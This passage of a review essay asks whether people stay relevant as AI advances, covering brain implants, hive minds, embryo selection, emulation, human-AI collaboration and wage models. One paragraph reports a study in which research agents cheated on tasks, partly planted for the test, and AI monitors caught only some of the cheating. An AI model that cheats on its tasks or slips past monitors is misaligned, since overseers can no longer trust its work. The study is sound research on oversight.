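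The figure of 10 bits per second is approximate. Zheng and Meister's own survey includes 39 bits per second for speech across 17 languages and up to 50 for recognising objects, but even 50 is 20,000 times slower than a megabit per second. Neuralink's best cursor rate is close to what they predicted, but poor decoding of brain signals could produce the same rate, so the match doesn't confirm that the brain is the limit.

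One reply is that the rate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist who did not take part in the work, told The New York Times (2024) that including them would make it vastly higher. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, which are the ones that matter for keeping up with a machine's thinking.

Matt Angle, who leads Paradromics and therefore has a product to defend, accepts that decisions may be slow. His reply concerns experience and control. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, takes 14 groups of joints, allows each 10 positions and records them 10 times a second. Describing the body's posture then takes

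14 × log₂(10) × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second

A few words of narration would not satisfy a paralysed person who wants to move naturally or a blind person who wants to see their children's faces. Angle also points out that a device may need detailed recordings to extract a short message, much as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a number plate. These are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but they do not show that an implant would speed up anyone's reasoning. Angle remarks that, if Zheng and Meister are right, our thinking may be the best candidate for replacement.

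Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* adds the case of a pianist, who reads a score, listens, works the pedals and makes artistic decisions at the same time. The biomedical engineer Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains how a slow stream of decisions could be enough for such a performance. Someone turning a Rubik's cube chooses a face to turn, and practised movement, touch and the cube's mechanism complete the turn. Jiang also considers copying a pattern of brain activity from one pianist to another. The pattern would have to match the second pianist's hands, muscle control, senses and past experience, so more stimulation might speed up practice but could hardly replace it. He leaves open whether an implant could write purely factual knowledge into the brain.

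Jiang is more open than Zheng and Meister to the possibility that the brain contains a faster stream of plans or meanings. All existing measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so nobody has ruled it out. But he distinguishes what a device can decode from what a person means to express. The brain may prepare several words before the person settles on one, or prepare an action and then cancel it. An implant could raise its data rate by sending all of this material, but a computer that acted on it would be using words and actions the person had not chosen. If the person has to confirm each message, the rate depends on how fast they can do so. Good prediction helps by reducing the number of choices, as it does on a phone keyboard, and Jiang expects this to bring real gains that eventually level off.

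A fast channel for writing information into the brain might still enrich what people perceive, and nobody has tested one in healthy adults. But on present evidence, implants can bring a paralysed person up to roughly the speed of other people, and there is little reason to expect them to improve people's reasoning far beyond the normal level.

### Linked brains and hive minds

People could also connect their brains to one another. Linda Jiang and colleagues at the University of Washington did this without surgery in *BrainNet* (2019). Groups of three played a simplified Tetris in which the only decision was whether to rotate a falling block to fill a gap. Two "senders" could see the whole screen, while the "receiver" could see the block but not the gap.

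Each sender answered yes or no by looking at one of two lights that flashed at different speeds, and electrodes on the scalp detected which one. A computer sent the answer over the internet to a magnetic coil at the back of the receiver's head. The receiver saw a flash of light, caused by a pulse from the coil, if the answer was "rotate" and saw nothing if it was "don't rotate". Electrodes on the receiver's scalp then detected the receiver's own choice in a similar way, and the senders could correct it in a second round.

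Five groups took part and got 81.25% of the decisions right on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also deliberately corrupted one sender's messages, and the receivers learned to rely more on the other sender. So a brain can use such a signal and even judge how reliable its sender is. But each sender transmitted only one bit per round, so the receiver got at most four bits per trial. If half the blocks needed turning and errors were equally common both ways, the receiver's final answer contained about 0.3 bits of information about the correct one. Speech would have been faster. Each person still reasoned separately, so BrainNet is far from a shared mind.

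The philosophers John Danaher and Steve Petersen argue in *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* (2021) that a hive mind, a group so closely linked that it acts or perhaps thinks as one, is plausible enough to take seriously and might be a good thing. One of their arguments, which they call "axiological openness" (openness about what is valuable), is that our values developed in societies of separate individuals, so we shouldn't assume that they settle what would be good in a very different kind of society. Their other argument is that a hive mind could allow a form of flourishing.

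The first argument weakens the case against hive minds but adds little to the case for them. If present values are a poor guide to such a society, nobody can use them to recommend it with any confidence either. The case for hive minds therefore rests mainly on the second argument, which faces several objections.

Losing individuality might make the group worse at thinking as well as less pleasant to belong to. Groups benefit from members who notice different things and make different mistakes, and closely linked minds could converge on the same error. A loose link that let people keep some thoughts private would reduce this danger, though it would give up some of the closeness that Danaher and Petersen value.

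Consent problems are harder to fix by design. Nobody can know what membership is like before joining, and a member whose wishes have blended with the group's may no longer be able to want to leave. Outside pressure can also undermine consent. Erler and Müller worry that soldiers could be ordered to use risky brain interfaces, but they are less concerned for now about pressure on civilians to accept implants. If people who stay out become obsolete, as the merger argument holds, that prospect would also pressure them to join, making their choice only weakly voluntary.

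Merging with others may not preserve the people who merge. If four scientists linked their brains and became a single agent with one set of plans, that agent might be brilliant, but the scientists would not obviously have stayed relevant, because they may no longer exist as agents. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues similarly that what Altman considers a good outcome of merging with machines would mean the complete disappearance of humanity. The best reply comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is the continuation of memories, intentions and character, even if no one person continues. If he was right, the scientists might have little to regret. But accepting this reply means giving up the original aim of keeping individual people relevant.

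### Genetic selection

Genetic selection would leave adults as they are and try to give the next generation more capable brains. Parents using IVF could have several embryos tested and implant the one whose genes predict the highest intelligence. The expected gain is

gain = i × s

Here s is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among the embryos, and i is how many standard deviations the best embryo tends to be above the average. For ten embryos, i is about 1.54.

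In an influential estimate, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) set s at 7.5 IQ points. Choosing the best of ten embryos would then add about 11.5 points, and the best of a hundred about 19. If a whole population gained 11.5 points and the spread stayed the same, people with an IQ above 145 would be about nine times as common. This is the strongest argument for genetic selection, since a few more exceptional scientists could matter more than a slightly higher average.

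Ehud Karavani and colleagues found a much smaller effect in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019). With the technology of the time, they expected an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points. The disagreement is mostly about prediction. About half of the relevant genetic variation lies between siblings, so if a test explains a share R² of the differences in IQ across a population,

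s ≈ 15 × √(R²/2)

A value of 7.5 requires an R² of 0.5, meaning that the test explains half of all differences in IQ. The tests available in 2019 explained only a few per cent. Karavani and colleagues also stressed how uncertain the result would be for any one child. In most of the large, real families they studied, the child with the highest genetic score for height was not the tallest.

Companies now claim to do better. In 2024 The Guardian reported that Heliospect Genomics was offering customers a gain of more than six IQ points from choosing the best of ten embryos. By the formula above, that gain would require a test that explains about 13% or 14% of the differences in IQ, which is no longer far-fetched. But the gain is still a sales claim, and many couples produce fewer than ten usable embryos.

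The delay is a bigger problem than the size of the gain. A child from an embryo selected in 2026 will turn 25 in about 2052. Shulman and Bostrom also discussed skipping generations by growing eggs and sperm from an embryo's stem cells and repeating the selection in the laboratory. They thought five rounds might raise IQ by up to 65 points. Nobody can yet do this safely in humans, and the resulting child would still need two decades to grow up. Genetic selection could matter a great deal if AI progress stalled for a generation, but otherwise the children will grow up too late to compete.

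### Emulated minds

To emulate a mind, engineers would scan a brain in enough detail to record its cells and connections, build a computer model of each part and run the whole model. If it worked, the copy would remember the original person's life and think in the same way, but it could run faster every year as hardware improved, without any biological enhancement.

The economist Robin Hanson worked out the consequences of brain emulation in *The Age of Em* (2016), where an "em" is an emulated person. In his scenario, employers make many copies of the few hundred most productive people, because copying a trained worker costs little more than the hardware. Competition among the copies drives wages down to roughly what it costs to run one. A typical em thinks about a thousand times faster than a human, and the economy doubles every month or so.

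Biological people cannot earn a living in this economy. Hanson expects them to live as retirees far from the em cities, mostly in comfort, on the income from what they own. Even a small share of an economy growing that fast would soon be worth a fortune. Those who owned nothing would depend on charity or other people's insurance, and all biological people would depend on the ems' respect for property.

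The scenario keeps human minds in competition with machines, but hardly any human beings. Early scans would probably destroy the brain, because known methods cut preserved tissue into thin slices, so the original body could not be revived. Whether the person scanned lives on as the em is again Parfit's question, complicated by the fact that there may be a million copies.

Emulation has made less progress than any of the other routes. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, more than 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram is only one part of what a running copy would need. AI has advanced much faster without copying a brain, so if emulations are ever built, superintelligent machines will probably already exist.

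### Who does the work in a merged mind

Bostrom objects that if humans merged with machines, the machine part would soon do nearly all the work. He argues in *Superintelligence* that sending data into the brain faster would achieve little unless the parts that interpret the data also improved. Those parts make up almost the whole brain, and an artificial replacement for the whole brain would be an artificial general intelligence.

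The growth rates that motivate the merger make the problem worse. Suppose the human and machine parts contribute equally at first, and the machine part then grows tenfold a year. After t years the human share is

1 / (1 + 10ᵗ)

which is about 9% after one year, 1% after two and 0.1% after three. Computing power is not the same thing as useful work, and Genewein and colleagues allow that abilities may grow much more slowly. But slower growth only postpones the result, so long as the biological part stays the same size.

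The best reply is that AI could do most of the thinking and still serve the whole person, so the share of the work is the wrong thing to measure. Musk has compared AI to a third layer of the mind, and it could serve the other layers just as the cortex does now. The cortex already does most of a person's thinking, yet it spends much of its effort satisfying desires that come from older parts of the brain. Ten bits per second might even be enough to direct the machine layer, because picking one option among a million takes 20 bits, or about two seconds.

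This is a good answer on authority, but accepting it means giving up the hope that people would contribute much ability. It also assumes that the machine offers the right million options and wants to carry out the choice. The comparison with the brain doesn't guarantee that, because the machine part of a merged mind might be able to leave the body and carry on alone, which the cortex can't do.

An experiment from October 2026 shows the arrangement on a small scale. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, engineers spent 72 hours at the home of a trial participant who had lost his speech. One function they built lets him think "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, which an agent based on the AI model Grok then carries out on his computer by itself. The implant makes an enormous difference to him because he can't say the words aloud. A person who can speak or type could give Grok the same instruction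 without surgery, and Grok would do the same share of the work.

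## The view that people will remain part of mixed human and machine systems

Several writers expect ordinary cooperation between people and AI, without implants, to last. They think intelligence belongs to whole societies and AI extends a society that people already belong to, so they don't picture the future as a contest between people and machines. De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum (2026), in *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy*, give the premise that thinking and memory are spread across people and the objects they use, not contained in a single brain. For example, a ship's crew can work out its position from charts, instruments and several people's observations, even if no sailor could do it alone.

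### Intelligence as a property of societies

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), an essay in the journal Science, rejects the picture of superintelligence as one giant mind that keeps improving itself. It argues that every earlier jump in intelligence came from a new kind of social unit. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let each generation build on what the last had learned. Writing, law and bureaucracy then moved knowledge into institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what they did for the wider economy, so the accounting system was in effect more intelligent than he was. The essay presents large language models, which learn from the accumulated record of human communication, as the next step in this sequence.

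Their newest evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In an earlier study, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others found that two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, simulate a debate among several points of view that question and correct one another. They strengthened this debate and found that it accounts for the models' advantage on hard problems. Nobody had trained the models to debate in this way, and models rewarded only for correct answers gradually start doing it. Evans and colleagues expect the same principle to work on a larger scale, in "centaurs" that combine people and AI. One person might direct many agents in the morning and share a single AI with many other people in the afternoon.

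This is decent evidence that reasoning has a social structure, but little evidence that people will stay in the society. A model that can hold the debate by itself is a society with no human members. Evans and colleagues also describe agents that copy themselves, divide a problem among the copies and recombine the results. They assert that humans remain in the loop without arguing for it, and they expect most of the minds in the next intelligence explosion to be non-biological. Eight billion people alongside a trillion agents would make up 0.8% of the population. A tiny minority can be indispensable, as pilots are on an airliner, but only if it has some ability that the majority lacks.

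Their plan for governing such a society has the same gap. They want "institutional alignment", which would control AI systems through roles and rules, much as a court works because "judge" and "jury" are well-defined roles no matter who fills them. Different branches of government would run AI systems that check one another and check private companies. This is a sensible way to divide power, but if a role doesn't depend on who fills it, a machine may be able to fill it too. In one of their own examples, they want to avoid having a financial regulator hire business school graduates with spreadsheets to investigate AI-assisted trading.

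The network scientist Petter Holme, who counts Evans among his role models, replied in a blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He finds it hollow to argue that AI agents will become collectively superintelligent because humans are collectively intelligent. Groups also produce collective stupidity, and science now gains less from each extra unit of effort, which suggests to him that collective intelligence does not scale well. He speculates, without claiming to know, that intelligence may have outweighed stupidity long enough to bring humanity to its present knowledge, and that the two now cancel out, leaving both people and agents stuck. He wants researchers to find out whether this is so before going further. He also wants them to stop relying on analogies with human society, since commercial pressure may soon make AI agents quite unlike people.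 He warns about vested interests too, and the Science essay's three authors all have positions at Google.

Evans and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but their essay partly answers Holme. They agree that today's models hold only one unstructured conversation, and they want designers to borrow hierarchy, specialised roles and organised disagreement from research on human teams. If that worked, it would reduce the stupidity. Falling returns in science are also weaker evidence than Holme needs, because science is still progressing, only more slowly. Holme questions whether societies of agents will become superintelligent at all. If he is right, people's place is safer than the essay suggests, because no machine society would leave them far behind.

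### Institutions as superintelligences

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. In a November 2025 talk, reported in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he gave corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as examples, because each can do things that no person can do alone. He rejects the story of a race between people and machines. The Berkman Klein Center's announcement of the talk, *How to be the Superintelligence You’ve Been Waiting For*, invites people to become a self-aware global superintelligence together with their machines and environment.

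Weyl's example of an institution becoming more intelligent is Kaizen, the system of continuous improvement that Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. Nobody can teach every worker everything about making a car, so managers had to guess which information mattered most. Workers who received well-chosen facts about the whole process and their part in it became better at improving their own step. For example, someone who fits doors might handle them differently after learning how often the paint shop has to repair scratches.

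Weyl also stresses common knowledge, which is what everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. In the story of the emperor's new clothes, each person can see that the emperor is naked, but they can act on it together only after a child laughs aloud. He thinks that censorship and divisive social media destroy common knowledge. He wants more tools such as Polis, used in Taiwan, which shows people which camp a comment comes from and what opposing camps have in common.

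Weyl argues for keeping people and AI together because AI separated from people would lack the feedback that keeps it within safe limits, which makes it dangerous, and would have no part in production or in what people do, which makes it useless. The point about feedback is plausible, but the one about usefulness depends on whether people are still doing the producing. Kaizen showed that workers already on the line do better when they understand the process, but not how they would compare with a line that had no workers. If a car company automated its last factory, it would still be a superintelligence in Weyl's sense, but its former workers would no longer be part of it.

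### Co-superintelligence

Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, turn the general idea into a plan for AI research. Both work at Meta, where many colleagues are trying to build AI that improves itself. Weston and Foerster want laboratories to aim instead for "co-improvement", which means building AI that is good at doing research with people, so that each makes the other more capable. They use "co-superintelligence" to mean the abilities people would gain with AI's help that go beyond what humans can do now.

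| Stage of research | What people and AI would do together |
|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Define goals, identify current failures and propose unexplored directions |
| Building a test | Agree on what to measure, construct the benchmark and refine it |
| Inventing a method | Brainstorm algorithms, model designs and training data |
| Designing an experiment | Plan the procedure and the comparisons |
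| Carrying it out | Write the code and run the steps |
| Analysing errors | Study successes and failures, with AI covering large numbers of cases |
| Making it safe | Develop values and safety methods, then test them through all the stages above |
| Communicating it | Draft the results and check that they are clear and correct |

Weston and Foerster expect collaboration between people and AI to be faster than autonomous self-improvement because the two are currently good at different things. Past breakthroughs combined new data with new methods. For example, ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was followed by AlexNet, a neural network that learned from it. Researchers tried many approaches that failed before each breakthrough, so better help with research should bring the next one sooner. AI also became much better at coding once companies concentrated on it, and Weston and Foerster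 think collaboration would improve with the same effort.

They expect it to be safer because people could see what was happening and change direction at every stage. An autonomous system told to "solve AI" might pursue a version of the goal that ignores human needs. People working with AI might also discover safety methods that neither would find alone, perhaps including mathematical proofs that a system is safe.

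Weston and Foerster write that AI will "continue to outpace us in more and more dimensions" and that in the long run it will surpass people by a large margin on every task. If co-improvement succeeds, they expect it to produce a superintelligence that can improve itself, which could then continue without human partners. They nevertheless envision people as "always a necessary" part of decisions. Their argument about speed does not support the word "always", because it depends on AI being too immature to do the research by itself.

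In *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin et al., 2026), Weston and other colleagues later tested one stage of the plan by having Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 build benchmarks for AI research agents with varying amounts of human direction. A valid benchmark is more useful if strong models still do badly on it, so lower scores are better. One benchmark required judging whether scientists had properly answered their reviewers' criticisms. Muse Spark scored 84.4 on the version built with one sentence of human direction, but 43.5 on the version for which a person had written a detailed specification and chosen the source material. When Muse Spark chose and built a benchmark by itself, it scored 90 on it.

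Detailed direction clearly helped, although the experiment can't separate the value of a person's judgment from the value of better sources, and the unaided result comes from a single run. Li and colleagues expect the pattern to change as models improve, but they do not yet know how to delegate deciding which problems are worth making difficult.

The same paper offers some support for the safety argument. Li and colleagues asked AI monitors to find the exact commands with which research agents had cheated, and the best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored about 65 out of 100. Most of the cheating had been planted for the test. A laboratory that relied only on AI to monitor its research agents would therefore miss a good deal of cheating, though a person might miss more because a typical transcript is a million characters long.

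In *Import AI 437*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) calls co-improvement a sensible goal that may be hard to achieve, and suspects that its supporters may be "grasping for a world that is unlikely to exist". He has since estimated a chance of about 60% that an AI system will train a stronger successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. Clark helps run a company that might build such a system, so he has inside knowledge but also an interest in the answer.

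### Licklider's interim

People have doubted how long the partnership would last since it was first proposed. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) modelled it on the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the wasp, which cannot eat without the tree. People would set goals, suggest hypotheses and judge the results, while computers would do the routine work.

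In 1957 Licklider, a psychologist by training, kept track of his working hours to find out how much of his work was routine. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent it on tasks such as searching for information, plotting graphs and converting other people's data. Once he spent several hours making six experiments comparable, then needed only seconds to see what he wanted to know. He was the only subject, and he hoped he was not typical.

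If a computer did that 85% instantly, the same person could get through nearly seven times as much work (1/0.15). This is a strong case for partnership, but the same arithmetic shows why the partnership might end. The person's 15% would take up all the time, so no improvement to the computer's part could make the pair faster, and anyone who wanted more speed would have to automate the person's part.

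Licklider thought symbiosis was probably not the final form of complex technology, and he was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. Before then he expected a "fairly long interim". An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves until 1980. Licklider calculated that this left five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He predicted that those years would be the most creative and exciting in intellectual history. He expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years".

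He also described "humanly extended machines", in which people do the jobs that engineers have not managed to automate, but he refused to call this symbiosis. A content moderator who checks only the posts that software can't classify works in such a system today. The moderator is part of the system and makes a real contribution, but has less to do each time the software improves.

### What would keep people in the system

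The prediction that mixed systems will need people because they work better with human involvement is easily confused with the proposal to build systems that need people whether or not this makes them work better. Evans and colleagues are making a prediction when they write that humans remain in the loop. Weston and Foerster predict that people will be useful for now, and they also propose building systems so that people are always necessary.

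Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that an AI system that treats the world as fixed will undermine itself, because people change their behaviour once the system is in use. For example, a navigation app that sends every driver down a quiet road soon makes the road busy. They therefore want developers to train and test AI among others who adapt to it, and to preserve human agency as part of the system's structure. Their argument gives even a selfish developer a reason to pay attention to people, as long as people's reactions affect the result. It gives a weaker reason to let people decide anything, since a developer can study people's reactions closely, as advertisers do, without giving them a say.

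Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, thinks people and AI could form a permanent partnership like those found in biology. Parents' AI devices would pass their algorithms on to their children's devices, and evolution would begin to act on each person and device as a unit. But this scheme relies on customs that people would have to maintain, so it too is a proposal. Permanent membership also has drawbacks. The bacteria that became mitochondria, the parts of our cells that supply energy, have kept their place for over a billion years but have lost most of their genes and can no longer live alone. *Cognition spaces* (2026) raises the possibility that evolution acting on pairs of people and AI would follow pressures that no longer make sense in terms of human values.

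Weston and Foerster's two arguments for co-improvement, speed and safety, differ greatly in how well they would hold up if a competitor declined to take part. While co-improvement is faster, a company has its own reasons to keep people involved. Once it becomes slower, only the safety argument remains, and a company that acts on it bears the whole delay while everyone shares the benefit. Some companies are already pursuing self-improving AI instead. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) quotes a start-up that advertises "safe, self-improving superintelligence" and the researcher Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence.

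Customers might resist machines. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe an experiment in which bots drew more cooperation from people than other humans did, but lost the advantage once people knew they were bots. A rule that machines must identify themselves could therefore preserve some jobs that depend on cooperation. Governments could also require a person's approval for certain decisions, or companies could agree with one another to keep people in their research. Any of these measures might protect people's wages or their right to decide even after they stop improving the work. But such rules need someone strong enough to enforce them, and people have more power to demand them while companies still depend on their labour.

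## The view that people will keep a place through trade and ownership

Some economists think people could keep paid work without rules to protect it, even if machines did every job better. They borrow the idea from international trade theory, which explains why a country that is worse at producing everything still has something worth selling. Others expect wages to collapse but think people could live well on what they own.

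### Comparative advantage and the wage limit

Suppose that in an hour, a machine can produce 100 units of research or 50 units of care for the elderly, while a person can produce 1 unit of research or 5 of care. The machine is a hundred times better at research and ten times better at care. But it gives up 2 units of research for each unit of care it produces, while the person gives up only 0.2. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in care, meaning they give up less of other output to produce it.

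If the person spends an hour on care, the machine can spend a tenth of an hour less on it and produce 10 extra units of research. If the person did research instead, they would add only 1 unit. So a person can be worse than the machine at everything and still have useful work to do.

The same numbers limit what the person can earn. An hour of human care replaces a tenth of a machine-hour. If a machine-hour costs $10, then

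wage limit = $10 × 1/10 = $1

Nobody who cares only about the result will pay the person more, because $1 of machine time would do the same job.

A wage of $1 an hour would buy more than it seems to if machines made everything. When a machine-hour costs $10, a unit of care costs 20 cents, so the wage buys 5 units. If the price of a machine-hour fell to 10 cents, the wage would fall to one cent but still buy 5 units, because the price of care would fall by the same proportion. The danger is that some things, such as land, don't get cheaper as machines do. If food and a room cost $20 a day, a worker who earns $8 for an eight-hour day can't afford them.

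Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, call labour economically redundant when its wage falls below the cost of keeping a worker alive. They point out that trade theory takes a country's workers as given and covers how best to use them, but not whether they earn enough to eat. *Why I'm worried about job loss* similarly argues that comparative advantage implies nothing about wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains.

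Korinek and Juelfs also calculate how quickly workers could become redundant. Suppose replacing a worker in the hardest job costs $1 billion when machines first become able to do it, and a worker needs $1,000 to survive. If the machine's cost halves every two years, it will fall to $1,000 in about 40 years. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task is falling at least fourfold a year. At that rate, the same drop would take ten years.

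### Whether scarce computing power would protect wages

The price of machine time depends on what else the machine could do, as well as on what it costs to run. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) bases its case for human jobs on this point. In its example, a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value by acting as a doctor for an hour, or $2,000 by acting as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. The human should still see the patient, because using the AI as a doctor would give up $2,000 to gain $1,000. She does a fifth of the AI doctor's work, so she frees a fifth of the computing power, which is worth $400 in engineering. The wage limit is therefore $400, and her $200 is below it.

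Smith thinks this would remain true however much computing power people built. More AI would make society richer, and a richer society would pay more for AI's most valuable uses, which would keep machines too expensive for their least valuable ones. But he says this protection requires a shortage that affects machines and not people. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, yet their numbers fell sharply once motor vehicles could make better use of the urban land and human attention that horses needed. People and AI both need energy, and if the owners of AI bid up the price of energy far enough, people might be unable to afford fuel or even food. Smith thought in 2024 that the difficulty of making chips might limit the supply of AI before energy did.

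Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, replies that comparative advantage is compatible with any wage, including one too low to buy food. He uses a standard model of the economy in which output Y depends on labour L, capital K, land W and the level of technology A:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, where a + b + c = 1

The wage equals the extra output from one more worker. If an AI can do any job a person can, adding AIs has the same effect as adding workers.

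Suppose that a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1. If labour grows tenfold and nothing else changes, wages fall by 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, they fall by only 21%, and a 26% improvement in technology would cancel the loss. Even if labour and capital both grew a millionfold, a fourfold improvement in technology would restore wages. With these numbers, scarce land would take a long time to ruin workers. A quick collapse would be more likely if AIs multiplied much faster than the factories, roads and railways they needed. Land would matter much more if it were harder to replace with other inputs than this model assumes.

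Barnett thinks better technology might keep wages up for years after AI can do every job. He doesn't expect it to do so forever, because technology has physical limits. Improving productivity by 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply it by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slowed, scarce land and energy would push wages down. Wages could then stay below subsistence, because AIs could keep working for less than a human's food costs. Without AI, starvation would eventually reduce the number of workers and bring wages back up to subsistence. Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100.

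Smith now agrees with much of this. In his later repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he stresses that he only ever claimed good jobs were possible, and he identifies AI's demand for land and energy as the real economic danger. He wants laws that stop data centres from taking too much of either. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to his original essay, objects that the theory's simplifying assumptions break down in a world with strong AI. The most important one here is that the supply of machine time stays limited. Companies can build more machines, so an enforceable legal limit might protect wages where comparative advantage alone would not.

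### The growth models

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into tiny tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. In its model, machines gradually become able to do harder tasks. The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another.

Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, with units chosen so that one unit of either does the same amount of work on a task that both can do. A worker earns more than an equivalent unit of capital as long as

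K / L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

If there is ten times as much capital as labour, this stops being true when machines can do 10/11 of all tasks, or about 91%. After that, the remaining human tasks don't need everyone, so some people have to compete directly with machines. In one of Korinek and Suh's calculations, wages grow until machines can do a little over 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% by the time they can do 91%. Wages in this calculation collapse while about 9% of tasks still require people, whereas Smith's summary of the model places the collapse when machines take over the last task.

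Saving can prevent the collapse, because with more capital, machines can take over a larger share of tasks before labour stops being scarce. If some tasks always remain too hard for machines, the outcome depends on how quickly the share left for people shrinks. The table uses the parameters from Korinek and Suh's simulations.

| Yearly fall in the share of tasks only people can do | Long-run growth in wages | Labour's share of income |
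|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year | Stays well above zero |
| 12% | 12% a year | Falls towards zero |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse | Falls towards zero |

In the middle row, output grows by 18% a year, so workers get much richer even as their share of it shrinks. Korinek and Suh formally state that labour's share rises to one in this case, but that must be a slip, because wages grow more slowly than output in their own formulas.

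If there is a limit to how hard human tasks can be, machines eventually do them all, and wages collapse however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation after 20 years and after five. In the five-year case, wages collapse after about three years. They also simulate a burst of automation that leaves some very hard tasks for people. Wages collapse in that case too, but start to recover around year nine, once there is enough capital to make labour scarce again.

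Adding a scarce natural resource makes the outlook for wages worse, as Barnett would expect. When minerals receive 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years, even with slow automation and an endless supply of hard tasks. After about 25 years, labour is no longer scarce. AI that speeds up invention improves the outlook by raising the returns to both labour and capital.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that machines will be able to do every kind of work with some finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing will grow without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, from supplementary work, which people value but growth does not require. Producing energy is probably bottleneck work, while live music is probably supplementary. In his model, machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people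 may do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because the computing power is worth more elsewhere.

No wage can then exceed the value of the computing power that would replace the worker. That value settles at a constant level above zero. Smith is therefore right that machine time need not become worthless, but in this model its price does not keep rising as society gets richer. Total output grows with computing power, and labour's share of income can be no larger than

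human computing / (human computing + machine computing)

where human computing is the amount machines would need to reproduce everyone's work. Restrepo puts the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations per second and cites estimates for one brain that range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would then equal thousands to millions of times as much computing power as all of today's machines. If machine computing grew tenfold a year, which is Genewein and colleagues' estimate for effective computing power, it would catch up in roughly four to seven years. Labour's largest possible share would by then be one half, and it would keep shrinking.

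Restrepo nevertheless finds that total wages would be higher than before AI. Workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. If they would earn more there, in a competitive market they would already have moved. But people in the zone would need land and energy, which the AI economy would also be bidding for. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if these resources are scarce, although he expects AI to help expand their supply. His assumption that they won't be scarce is the main reason his result is more optimistic than Barnett's.

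Individual workers could also lose a lot even if the total rises. When a new algorithm enables machines to do the last task that required a certain skill, the pay of workers with that skill falls immediately. Wages adjust more smoothly if the algorithms already exist and companies are waiting for enough computing power to use them.

Workers do better in Restrepo's version with AI scientists. If computing grows by 10% a year and the resulting discoveries raise productivity by 5% a year, total output grows by about 15% and wages by about 5%. Labour's share of output still falls towards zero, but an individual worker may care more about wage growth.

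### Tasks that remain bottlenecks

The wage limit applies only where a machine can do the work at some price. Suppose every operation in a hospital needed approval that only a person could give. As machines made the rest of surgery cheaper and better, the approver's wage could rise far above the cost of any machine.

But a bottleneck can be essential without employing many people. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy that needs a worker to press the "on" switch of its machines every morning. The machines don't run without that worker, but hiring a second would add almost nothing. If millions of people compete for the job, its wage can still fall below subsistence. Bottlenecks could support a population only if they required a large part of its working time.

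High wages also give companies a reason to remove the bottleneck. Genewein and colleagues expect growing pressure to automate the tasks that still require people. The safest bottlenecks are therefore those that better technology can't remove. *What will remain for people to do* gives the example of moral limits, where people believe a human should make the judgment. A country might refuse to let a machine sentence anyone to prison even if its sentences were fairer and more consistent.

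### Customers who want a person

Korinek and Juelfs use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that people do because customers want a human, even though a machine could do it better and more cheaply. Priests, judges and lawmakers are possible examples. Korinek and Juelfs think such jobs require that customers can tell a person from a machine, still prefer the person when the machine has an equal or better record, and have enough income to pay.

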